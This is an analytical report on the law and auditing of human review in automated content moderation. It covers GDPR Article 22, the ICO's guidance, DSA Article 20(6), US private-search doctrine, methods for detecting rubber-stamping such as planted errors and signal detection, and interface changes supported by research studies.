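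This reduces the temptation to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, since a platform can often automate openly. But one restriction that matters a great deal for moderation covers decisions based on special category data, such as information about a person's ethnicity, health or political opinions. A platform may leave these decisions to software alone only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. A post in which somebody describes racist abuse may well reveal her ethnicity. If a platform uses that information in deciding to ban her, it needs a real reviewer unless one of those exceptions applies.

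The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, set out what such a reviewer must do in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making). She should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data it used. She must review every decision about a person in this way. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The company should also record how she was involved.

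The reviewer also has to act before the company applies the decision, while she can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer objects. In its view, those decisions lack meaningful human involvement. So a platform's ban can fall outside the rules on automated decisions only if someone reviews it before it takes effect. Review on appeal is one of the safeguards the rules require after software has decided, and checking a sample of decisions doesn't change the legal status of the rest.

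The ICO applies the distinction to platforms in *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, a page that still refers to the old Article 22. If a classifier removes every post that scores above a threshold, the decision is solely automated. The removal also has a significant effect if, for instance, the user earns most of her income from her videos. The ICO's example is a service that can tell which of its removals have such effects. In its newer draft, the ICO advises companies that can't reliably identify the people who will be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone.

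When software removes only exact matches to a list of links or files that people have already judged, the ICO thinks the removal isn't necessarily a solely automated decision, because the human judgment came first. A system that looks for similar images or estimates the probability of a violation is more likely to make solely automated decisions.

X made what sounds like the same argument in Amsterdam and lost. Someone who puts an abusive image on a list has judged that image, but whoever told X's software to look for the Dutch word for child pornography had never seen Mekić's post. The two positions could still conflict over a simple word filter. In its draft, the ICO says that a system that merely applies a rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards, may not be making a decision. A platform could describe a ban on a listed slur that way, and the shopkeeper would then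 not be protected because the rule was crude.

The exception for exact matches also creates a problem when the list is wrong. If the copies of the Colombian cartoon that Meta removed had been exact matches, each removal would have counted, under the ICO's reasoning, as carrying out a human decision, even though that decision was a mistake and no person had looked at any of those posts. The rest of data protection law would still have applied, but not the right to have a person reconsider the decision.

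### Must a person look at every complaint?

The Digital Services Act regulates a later stage, when users complain to the platform about a moderation decision. They can challenge nearly any decision, from a ban to a hidden comment, including a decision to leave a reported post up. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't depend on how seriously the decision affects them. Article 20(4) requires the platform to handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, and to reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was unjustified. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified" staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

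Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that this does not require a person to examine each complaint. They point to the word "supervision", which seems to allow staff to oversee the process from a higher level. They also cite recital 58, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which calls for complaint-handling systems that are easily accessible, lead to fair outcomes "and are subject to human review where automated means are used". In that sentence, "subject to human review" describes the systems, not the complaints.

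Their reading of the recital is grammatically sound, and it conveniently supports a policy they favour on other grounds, in which experts review samples of decisions. But it leaves the second half of Article 20(6) with little effect. The words "not solely on the basis of automated means" describe the decisions, and a platform takes a decision on each complaint. Suppose a classifier removes a post and its score also settles the appeal, as happened with the video from near Al-Shifa Hospital. Nobody at the platform has read the complaint, so it is hard to see how the decision could rest on anything except automated means, however well qualified the people who check the system once a month are.

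Those who want a person involved in every case can also point to the GDPR, where regulators and courts already apply the word "solely" to individual decisions. The ICO's rejection of spot checks follows from that. A user could reasonably be surprised if "solely automated" had a looser meaning when she complained about a ban than when the platform imposed it.

This stricter reading also has a difficulty. If the legislators had wanted a person to decide every complaint, they could have written that staff must decide it, and "supervision" would be an odd word to choose. One way to give both phrases meaning is to let software prepare each answer but require a person to take part before it goes out, with qualified staff in charge. That person could use the machine's draft but would still need to be able to change it, and confirming it without looking would raise the same problem as with Uber's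 team in Kraków.

Griffin and Stallman also point out that the Act contains almost nothing about moderators' pay, working conditions, qualifications or training, apart from some duties on the largest platforms to publish information. They find this remarkable if the Act really depends on an enormous workforce to correct machines. The omission is some evidence for their view, though legislators often require a result without regulating the work behind it. Either way, the Act unfortunately doesn't define "appropriately qualified", so a platform with three moderators who speak Estonian can dispute whether a person who relies on a translation tool qualifies.

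Their argument that it is impractical to have people review every contested decision is weaker. They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who thinks that even the appealed fraction would overload any realistic workforce. But at the complaint volumes in the Danish government's figures, spending two minutes on every complaint from EU users of Facebook and Instagram would occupy only about 480 of Meta's roughly 5,900 moderators for the EU. Complaints might multiply if users learned that a person would read them, and some languages have hardly any moderators. Even so, the case for the looser reading of the law has to rest mainly on its text and on whether such brief reviews do any good.

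Both readings give the same result for the most severe penalties. Griffin and Stallman think that someone who will lose all access to a platform should generally be able to reach a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam, and should get a more than cursory review. If the ban is significant and the platform relies on its contract with the user, Article 22 of the GDPR already gives the user a right to human intervention. The dispute over Article 20(6) therefore matters most for lesser penalties, such as the removal of a single photograph posted by a shopkeeper. The stricter reading requires a person to take part in answering her complaint, while the looser one entitles her only to a reply from software that people supervise.

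Mekić sued X under the Digital Services Act after it hid his account without telling him. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court found breaches of Articles 12 and 17. X had given users no single point of contact, and it had not given Mekić the clear and specific statement of reasons that Article 17 requires. The ruling concerned what a platform must tell a user when it restricts him, so the court did not have to decide who must read his complaint.

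### When a platform's report reaches the police

American criminal procedure has a much simpler test, which is whether the reviewer opened the file. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. Under the private-search doctrine, police without a warrant may look only at what a private party has already looked at.

Suppose a platform's classifier judges that a private attachment shows child abuse, and the platform reports it to NCMEC, which passes the report to the police. If an employee opened the image first, an officer who opens it sees what she saw. If no employee opened it, the officer learns what the picture shows, which the company didn't know, and the defendant can argue that opening it was a new search that needed a warrant.

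An exact hash match is harder to classify. The prosecution can argue that an employee once viewed an identical file, so opening the copy reveals practically nothing new. The defence can answer that nobody at the company opened this defendant's attachment, and that an officer learns much less from a label such as "apparent child abuse" than from the picture. The reliability of the hash supports the prosecution, but a more accurate hash wouldn't answer the defence's objection, which is about whose file was searched.

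For this purpose, the quality of the reviewer's judgment hardly matters. A reviewer who opens an image and confirms the flag after two seconds without thinking has still seen it. Her review would count as a token gesture under the GDPR, but it can affect whether the police needed a warrant. A platform that wants its reports to be usable therefore has a reason to make employees open such files, even when the match is nearly certain and human review doesn't make the decision more accurate. This conflicts with sparing moderators the worst images. The police can avoid the problem by getting a warrant before they open the file, though this takes longer.

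### What counts as proof

| Rule | Decision it concerns | What counts as human involvement | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A penalty with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone with authority to change the decision weighs all the relevant data | Setting the system's parameters, or a symbolic check |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, in the ICO's draft | The same | A trained person with discretion reviews each case before the penalty applies | Spot checks, designing the system, or review only after an objection |
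| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6), stricter reading | The answer to a user's complaint | A person takes part in each answer | A rejection that only software has considered |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6), Griffin and Stallman's reading | The same | Qualified staff supervise the complaint system | A system that nobody supervises |
| US private-search doctrine | Police opening a reported file without a warrant | An employee has already opened the file | A classifier's flag on a file that nobody has opened |

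Most of these tests concern the conditions of the review, not its results. A reviewer may have authority, training and access to the whole post, and still confirm every flag that reaches her. On paper, she could meet all of the ICO's criteria except perhaps the one about taking the relevant data into account, and a company could easily claim she had done that. The Amsterdam appeal judges came closer to testing for real judgment when they looked for cases in which Uber's team had contacted a driver before deciding.

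Their ruling also shows how much depends on whether the user challenges the review. The first court accepted the same risk team's review as real because nobody had disputed it. A banned user can't easily do that if she never learns whether a person looked at her account, so her access to the platform's records can decide the case.

Mekić has taken this further than anyone else in these disputes. X keeps a chronological log, called Guano, of every action taken on an account, and the Rechtbank Amsterdam ordered the company to give him access to his personal data in it. X released the notes with large parts blacked out, arguing that they contained trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on X's appeal on 14 April 2026, according to Kathmann and Dassen's (2026) questions to the Dutch government, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*.

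The judges read the unredacted notes. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), they rejected most of X's objections because the company had pointed to general risks and couldn't explain why showing these labels to this user would help anyone get around its systems. X could leave out its employees' names. It could also give only the date of each automated action, because exact times might help people who run bots learn how fast the software responds.

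A user who obtains such a log may be able to see whether a person was involved, and whether that was before or after the penalty. Names would rarely help him, but the time between a flag and its confirmation would, since it is difficult to argue that someone reviewed a year of posts if she confirmed the ban three seconds after the software proposed it. The court's concession covered automated actions because X's software works so fast, and that reason applies less obviously to the minute at which an employee pressed a button.

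## How can an auditor tell real review from rubber-stamping?

Mekić had to sue to see the log of a single account. An auditor with access to a platform's review queue can examine thousands of decisions and run experiments on how reviewers make them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The European Commission's rules for these audits define a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks", so an auditor may do more than read documents.

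The agreement rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but very different reviews can produce the same rate. A 98% rate could mean that reviewers rejected every false flag in a queue where 2% were false, or that they rejected only one in ten where 20% were false and wrongly removed 18 of every 100 flagged posts. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants organisations to track rejections, but treats the count only as a starting point for further investigation. The rate becomes more informative when the flags change. If engineers lower a threshold and many more false flags enter the queue, but reviewers still confirm 98%, they are probably not examining the posts.

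### Decision times

An auditor can use the length of each item's text or video to calculate the minimum time needed to review it, then count the confirmations that took less time.

Some fast confirmations are sound, since a reviewer who has removed the same picture twenty times doesn't need to read the caption again. The auditor should therefore measure speed only on posts where unread text could change the decision, such as posts with long captions flagged for slurs. If a reviewer spends three seconds or less on half of those posts before confirming the flag, she has read at most about a dozen words of each post in that half.

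A slow confirmation is weaker evidence of real review than a fast one is of rubber-stamping. The recorded time includes time when a video is loading or the reviewer is distracted. A moderator who knows that auditors look for fast decisions can also leave a post open for ten seconds before confirming the flag.

Platforms also have to record when they make decisions, because an auditor who can't establish even the day of a decision can't measure how many seconds it took. Ernst & Young's *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024), which covers YouTube, recommended that the company keep evidence, "including the date", of when it decides on a user's notice.

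Even coarse timing data can expose a problem. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the records that platforms send to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. X marked nearly all of its records as decided without any automation, although it had acted on practically all of the posts in them on the day they appeared. The researchers call this implausible. X may only have filled in the form wrongly, since its separate transparency report was much more consistent.

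### Planted errors

A seeded error is a post with a known wrong flag that the auditor puts into the queue. This method comes closest to the counterfactual test because the flag looks like any other but the post should stay up. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the practice "mystery shopping" and suggests repeating it.

Suppose an auditor plants 100 false flags and reviewers reject 40. The best estimate of *q*, the share of false flags they catch, is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. The auditor can conclude that the team confirms roughly half or more of such flags, but can't rank individual reviewers, because the interval for one who rejected four of ten is about 17% to 69%. Measuring *q* to within five percentage points would take about 370 planted flags.

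The auditor also needs flags known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would catch every planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools but did not measure how often the tools marked sound passages as errors, so a tool that marked every sentence might have done very well.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. If an auditor plants sand dunes flagged as nudity, reviewers will reject nearly all of them, and the auditor will learn little about how they treat quoted slurs. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Moderators can also lack information, as with the Argentine poem, which was permitted because of images that the reviewers didn't see. An auditor who plants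 only errors that are visible on the reviewer's screen won't measure mistakes of that kind, and will overestimate how many the team catches. The best material is probably the classifier's own past false flags, although these include only mistakes somebody has already found.

Moderators may learn to recognise planted items. They may notice that an account has no history or that a post is months old, and they can warn one another. The catch rate then measures how well they spot tests. Auditors can reduce this problem by planting recent, ordinary posts and using each only once. They can also compare decision times. A team that spends 30 seconds on planted posts and eight seconds on similar real ones has probably spotted the planted ones.

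It does less harm if moderators know only that tests take place. If testing is continuous, the extra alertness is part of how the team normally works. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. Ten items reveal little about one person, which is a good statistical reason to score the team and keep the results out of individual pay decisions. The platform should also ensure that confirming a planted flag doesn't penalise a real user or add the decision to the next classifier's training data.

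Planting graphic material is harder to justify, because adding it to a moderator's shift harms her for the sake of a measurement. Most seeded errors don't require it, because they are false flags on permitted posts, which are usually not graphic. An auditor may still need graphic material to test false flags on permitted posts such as news footage of a massacre, or correct flags on known violations. For these tests, the auditor can use posts that were going to reach the reviewer anyway and ask experts to decide the right answers afterwards. The samples should be small, because the experts then get the extra exposure.

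### A blind second opinion

In a blind second review, the auditor draws a random sample of flags that reviewers have already decided. Experts then judge the posts without seeing the machine's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. The auditor uses their answers to estimate the precision of the flags and the share of wrong flags that the reviewers caught.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) provides a good template for such an audit, which its researchers used to check data about decisions made under written rules. Three reviewers separately judged each of 400 items drawn at random from 6,913, without seeing the reference answer, the model's judgments or one another's. They then discussed their disagreements, used the text and the instructions to settle them, and recorded their reasons.

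That audit treated some of the original labels as correct, so it could not find mistakes in them. A moderation audit has the same weakness if the experts apply only the platform's internal manual. Experts following the manual's rule against inferring intent might also have confirmed the removal of the Argentine poem. They should also judge each post against the public policy and record where the two standards give different results.

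A random sample contains few mistakes when most flags are right. If 97% of flags are right, a sample of 400 includes about 12 false ones. If reviewers rejected six of those 12, the interval for *q* runs from about 25% to 75%. An auditor can plant as many known errors as she needs, but a random sample has the advantage of containing real ones.

The experts' own errors can make a good reviewer look poor. Suppose the experts recognise all 12 false flags but also misjudge 2% of the 388 correct ones. They will then report about 20 false flags, and a perfect reviewer, who rejected only the 12 that were actually false, would appear to catch 60%. Using several experts reduces this problem if they don't all make the same mistakes.

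For many posts, there may be no agreed right decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI in public services, measures correctness as agreement with labels that people assigned, but states that these labels "are themselves judgements and may be wrong". Hate speech is a harder case, since Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators often disagreed about it. If five experts split three to two over a flagged joke, a reviewer who confirms the flag may have thought carefully, and it would be wrong to call her decision a mistake.

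When experts disagree about some posts, an auditor can score reviewers only on the posts where the experts agree and report the disputed ones separately, with the size of the split. This score will somewhat overstate how well the reviewers perform, because posts that experts agree on tend to be easier.

HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people targeted by online hate, also restricted its test to clear cases. It reported 301 items that were very likely illegal to five platforms, after qualified lawyers had checked them and two people had assessed each one. It followed up with 134 complaints to the platforms and 50 cases before out-of-court bodies. This selection makes it hard for a platform to dismiss a wrong answer as a difference of opinion. But outsiders see only the outcome, so they can't tell whether a person or a program gave the answer. A test that uses only illegal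 posts measures missed violations, so a team that confirmed every flag might do well on it.

### Hiding the flag

An auditor can measure how much the flag itself affects reviewers by hiding it on a random share of items. The auditor also has to mix in posts that nobody flagged, because otherwise reviewers will know that every post in the queue was flagged. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a similar method for other kinds of decision, in which reviewers also receive randomly chosen people whom the algorithm had not selected, so that they can't blindly trust it. Random posts on a social network are mostly harmless, and a reviewer can clear them without thinking. Posts that scored just under the threshold for review make a better test because they look more like the flagged ones.

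Suppose a reviewer who can see the system's flags confirms 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the false ones. When the auditor hides the flags, she marks as violations 85% of the correctly flagged posts and 25% of the falsely flagged ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates a change in her ability to tell violations from acceptable posts from a change in her readiness to call a post a violation. Gaube and colleagues apply the theory to human oversight of AI, treating the overseer as someone who looks for cues that the system has gone wrong.

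Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a reviewer tells correct flags from false ones. When *d′* is zero, she confirms both at the same rate. The threshold is how much evidence she requires before she confirms a flag.

The theory assumes that each post gives her an impression of how bad it is, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right flags and one for false flags. Let *z* convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes about 1.04 and 95% becomes about 1.64. With *c* as the share of right flags she confirms and *q* as the share of false flags she rejects:

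*d′* = *z*(*c*) + *z*(*q*)

threshold = ½ × (*z*(*q*) − *z*(*c*))

| | Flag hidden | Flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags confirmed (*c*) | 85% | 95% |
| False flags rejected (*q*) | 75% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| Threshold | −0.18 | −1.08 |

A threshold of zero means the reviewer leans neither way, and a negative threshold means she leans towards confirming. Showing her the flag makes her much more willing to confirm. It also makes her worse at telling correct flags from false ones, presumably because she takes in less of the post. If only her willingness had changed, she would confirm about 47% of the false flags while confirming 95% of the correct ones, instead of the 70% she does confirm.

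Her results are almost exactly the 94% and 70% expected if she judged two posts in five as well as she does without the flag and confirmed the other three unread. But the flag could also produce the same figures by moderately influencing her decision on every post. Decision times can help separate the two explanations, because a reviewer who confirms three posts in five unread should have a cluster of very quick confirmations.

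An auditor who compares a reviewer's decisions with and without the flag in view also needs experts' answers for the posts. Suppose 80% of the flags in a queue are right, and the reviewer confirms 90 of every 100 with the flag in view and 73 without it. From those two rates, the auditor could conclude that the flag influences her, but not whether it misleads her. With the experts' answers, he can see that eight of the 17 extra confirmations are violations she would otherwise have cleared and nine are permitted posts.

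With 100 false flags in each group, an auditor could easily detect a gap as wide as 25% versus 70%, but could not reliably detect one of ten percentage points. Hiding flags also leads the reviewer to clear more real violations. For threats, a second person should review the post before it goes back up.

### Differences within one queue

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found in a study of recruitment that one process can contain both real review and rubber-stamping. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, employers who used automated scoring tools usually believed that their managers made the decisions. In one case study, a manager looked properly at the candidates the software had marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

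Some moderators may study posts that score 0.65 but confirm everything above 0.9. Their average will still be respectable, so an auditor will notice the difference only by dividing the results by score. The results also need to be divided by language and by rule. If reviewers catch 80% of false flags in a language that makes up 90% of the queue and 20% in another that makes up the rest, the average is 74%, which hides the weak review in the second language.

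Breaking results down by rule and language requires many planted errors. Planting 100 for each of ten rules in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 24,000. Meta's three Estonian-speaking moderators would receive 1,000 of them and would surely begin to notice. For small languages, an auditor would do better to combine related rules and collect results over a year. The auditor should publish the wide uncertainty intervals that remain, because substituting the average for all languages would be misleading.

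### What platforms have to publish

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the templates that platforms must use for their transparency reports under the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms first used them for the second half of 2025. They must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals, the number of moderators for each language, the number of complaints that led to a reversal, the median time to decide complaints, and the number of measures that software took alone.

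The templates have no field for the share of flags that reviewers reject, the time they spend on each item, or the results of any tests of their work. A platform can add information on its human reviewers' accuracy in a free-text field, but doesn't have to. The templates count measures that a platform processed solely by automated means and measures that it processed without any automation. A removal that software proposed and a person confirmed fits neither category well, so the reports are least clear about the decisions where rubber-stamping can occur.

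An auditor can't use the published precision figures to tell real review from rubber-stamping. Trujillo and colleagues list them for the eight largest social platforms, and most are close to perfect. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for its users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Platforms must describe how they calculate these figures, but the templates don't prescribe a method, so a platform could treat its reviewers' confirmations as proof that the flags were right.

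The breakdown by language was also poor. Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official languages. X covered seven languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

The EU's public database has a record for each moderation decision. The sample in the European Commission's *API and Schema* includes the dates of the post and the measure, whether software detected the post, and whether the decision was automated. It gives dates without times, so a two-second confirmation and a two-minute review would produce the same record. Platforms also fill in these fields inconsistently. Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation, but Trujillo and colleagues found that none of the 237 million Facebook and Instagram records from the six months they studied were marked as fully automated.

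The yearly audits could supply what the reports leave out, but so far auditors have done little testing. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first round for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that auditors often used the platform's own definitions as the standard. They also seemed to have run no broad tests, such as sending a platform many notices and watching how it responded. He considered the audit of X more ambitious than most.

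X's audit report for a later period (X, 2025) covers the rule that software alone may not decide users' complaints. The accounting firm BDO asked staff about the process, inspected records from the complaint system, and concluded that a qualified employee had made each decision. The published procedure doesn't include any check of whether those employees could recognise a wrong decision. Uber also said that qualified employees made the decisions in its Kraków team, and the Amsterdam judges found that assertion insufficient.

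A general error limit would not catch rubber-stamping either. In its audit of YouTube, Ernst & Young treated an error rate above 5% as material. A team that confirmed every flag on the queue where 97% of flags are right would have an error rate of 3%, within that limit.

### Figures to ask for

An auditor should ask for these figures for each review queue, with the number of items behind them:

1. The precision of the flags, according to experts who did not see the machine's verdict, and how often those experts disagreed.
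2. The shares of false flags rejected and right flags confirmed, from planted items and from a random sample of real ones.
3. The same two shares for posts on which the flag was hidden.
4. The share of confirmations that took less time than the item needs.
5. The number of rejected flags that a supervisor or another system later reinstated.
6. All of these by language, rule and classifier score.

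## What changes make human review better?

A platform that finds its reviewers confirming false flags has little evidence from real moderators on what to change. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with paid moderators at Snapchat. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a new appeals process with the volunteers who run a Reddit forum, and *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied Reddit moderators using software that selects cases for a panel. Most other evidence comes from laboratories, and several common proposals are only recommendations.

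### Deciding before seeing the flag

If a reviewer records her own verdict before the flag appears, she can't start from the machine's score. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation at the start, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure who saw the recommendation first were quicker than the other groups but followed wrong advice more often. People without time pressure didn't show this pattern. A moderator with 20 seconds to decide therefore probably gains more from judging before she sees the flag than an unhurried reviewer would. However, anyone could work out the answers to the puzzles, which isn't true of many decisions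 about insults.

Showing reviewers the flag after they have judged a post themselves may add little. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten sets of decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people who were wrong, they switched to its correct answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted people who were right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. This reluctance to switch protects lawful posts from false flags, but it also lets some violations through.

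A platform that hides flags from reviewers also has to mix in unflagged posts, as an auditor does. Adding one unflagged post for every four flagged ones would increase the number of reviews by 25%.

### What the screen shows

A platform can easily follow the Dutch regulator's advisory warning about red risk scores. The shopkeeper's reviewer could see "check against the rule on slurs" in grey type instead of "hate speech, 0.80" in red. She would still know which rule to apply, but not how sure the software was.

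More detailed displays can be more persuasive without being more useful. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined each car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusion from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the sources agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing the sources disagree hardly changed their decisions.

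A moderation system that scores a picture and its caption separately could affect reviewers in the same way. In a real system, agreement between the two scores may be a good sign that the flag is right, but a reviewer can't know how good unless somebody has measured it. Mishra and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, showing the separate results only when they conflict, along with what the conflict means for the system's reliability. For the shopkeeper, that might be a note that the photograph scored high, the caption scored low, and half of such flags turn out to be wrong.

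The reviewer also needs to see the whole post. The Oversight Board recommended this after the Argentine poem case, and it had already found the same problem in an earlier one about images of partially nude Indigenous women. Meta objected that longer reviews would create backlogs.

### Explanations that point at the text

Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. Of these, 800 had no explanation, 800 had a general description of the rule, and 800 had the relevant words marked and labelled, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. The order varied between moderators. In each set, 80% of posts broke the policy and came with a correct explanation, 10% broke it but came with a wrong explanation, and 10% broke no rule.

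Without explanations, moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Marked words cut this by 1.34 seconds (7.4%), or about half an hour over a shift of 1,500 items. The general description saved no time. Only nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with marked words. The three who became slower had all started with that format. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the marked words.

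Accuracy didn't change significantly in either direction, even on harmless posts and posts with wrong explanations. This is reassuring, because a large effect would probably have shown up with 25 people judging 80 harmless posts in each format. But the researchers told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, while the supervisor in India who wanted every yellow word gone gave the opposite instruction about a similar tool. The explanations were also better than software could produce at the time, because people wrote them and the researchers edited the deliberate mistakes to make them plausible.

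Language models have since made it easy to produce fluent explanations. In an early study, *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), 2,400 people rated a model's explanations highly for fluency and logic, but the explanations could persuade them to misjudge a post. The later experiments on persuasive explanations and on single suggested laws had similar results. An advantage of marking words is that the reviewer still has to read the post. Several Snapchat moderators said they needed the rest of it for context anyway.

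### A second reviewer

Let *e* be the share of false flags that one reviewer wrongly confirms. If a penalty requires two reviewers to confirm the flag, and their mistakes are independent, they wrongly confirm *e*² of the false flags together. For the reviewer in the earlier example, *e* is 15%, and two like her would let 2.25% through. If their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the share is

*e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

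If two reviewers are each wrong in 15% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 8.6% of cases. At a correlation of 1, both are wrong in 15%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. The two reviewers of the Argentine poem both saw only one of the eight images. Reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes when they use the same manual, lack the same language skills or can see the first verdict.

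Requiring two confirmations also lets more violations through, because either reviewer can wrongly clear one. Berger and colleagues propose a different rule, in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person decides only when they disagree. In their simulations on the ten sets of decisions, this rule was more accurate in every set than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person decided 22% to 49% of the cases.

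Their AI was right 77% of the time. When it was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than showing people the advice. In a moderation queue, the AI's flag already counts as a vote for a violation, so under this rule a penalty needs one reviewer to confirm it or two to reject it. The table gives the results for independent reviewers who each confirm 90% of correct flags and reject 85% of false ones.

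| Rule | Right flags confirmed | False flags rejected | Correct decisions when 32.5% of flags are right | Correct decisions when 97% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 85% | 86.6% | 89.9% |
| A second person decides if the first rejects the flag | 99% | 72% | 80.9% | 98.2% |
| Both must confirm | 81% | 98% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 94% | 95.0% | 97.1% |

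Berger and colleagues' rule suits threats in a queue where most flags are correct. It even does better than the 97% from rubber-stamping, though it catches fewer false flags than a single reviewer. For an account ban, where a mistake seriously harms the user, requiring two confirmations or a majority of three makes more sense. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend several independent reviews, along with training and clear guidelines, but their simulation didn't compare review rules.

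A platform can reserve panels for the posts its moderators are likely to disagree about. Koshy and colleagues trained a model on moderators' past decisions to predict which posts those are. On a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, sending a third of them to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller and more realistic set, in which crowd workers applied a real Reddit rule, 60% had to go to panels to achieve this. The system hides the other votes until a moderator has cast her own, which keeps her from following them. Moderators who tried it found its recommendations helpful, but the researchers tested whether decisions were consistent, not whether they were correct.

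### Time, language and expertise

A uniform quota gives reviewers too much time for obvious posts and too little for difficult ones. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults chose which post in each of 15 pairs was more likely to break a policy like X's. People took longer on harder pairs, and AI models that reason in writing also wrote more about them. A platform might therefore use the length of a model's reasoning to roughly predict how much time a reviewer needs. It would have to check the predictions against moderators' own times, since the participants were ordinary adults comparing two posts.

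Severity is a separate reason to allow more time. An exact copy of a known illegal image is severe but quick to recognise, while an ambiguous threat is severe and slow to judge. A platform could credit a two-minute review as six 20-second items, so that reading the whole quarrel behind a threat wouldn't lower a moderator's output. This recommendation follows from moderators' accounts of skipping slow items. Its cost depends on how many items qualify, and moderators may exaggerate difficulty to earn more credit.

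Routing posts to people who know the language and the context should help when extra time doesn't. The Snapchat moderators named slang, unknown words and missing cultural context as the most common reasons for being unsure. Berger and colleagues found that a strong second decision-maker improved results far more than a weak one harmed them, and suggest giving that role to senior staff. Platforms already sort queues by language, but small specialist queues fill up quickly. If only three moderators can read a post, it may wait for hours when another moderator could have reviewed it immediately with a translation tool.

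### Making it easier to disagree

Moderators who lose bonuses for rejecting a flag need protection more than a better interface. A platform could treat a rejection as correct until an expert who hasn't seen the flag finds otherwise, and make rejecting a flag take no more clicks than confirming it. The experiment in which an extra typing step led people to correct fewer errors supports the second change. The evidence for the first is moderators' testimony and regulators' advice. The drawback of the first change is that careless rejections also go unpunished for longer, so the platform needs enough experts to check a sample.

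Letting moderators send a post to a panel is a milder form of protection, because they can express doubt without risking their scores. The Reddit moderators in the *Venire* study said panels helped them resolve difficult cases more confidently.

A second AI could also raise doubt about a flag by writing the best case for leaving the post up, such as that the shopkeeper's caption asks who painted the slur. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments on second opinions in other tasks. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed the recommendation less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask another person for an opinion, in some cases they followed less wrong advice without rejecting more right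 advice.

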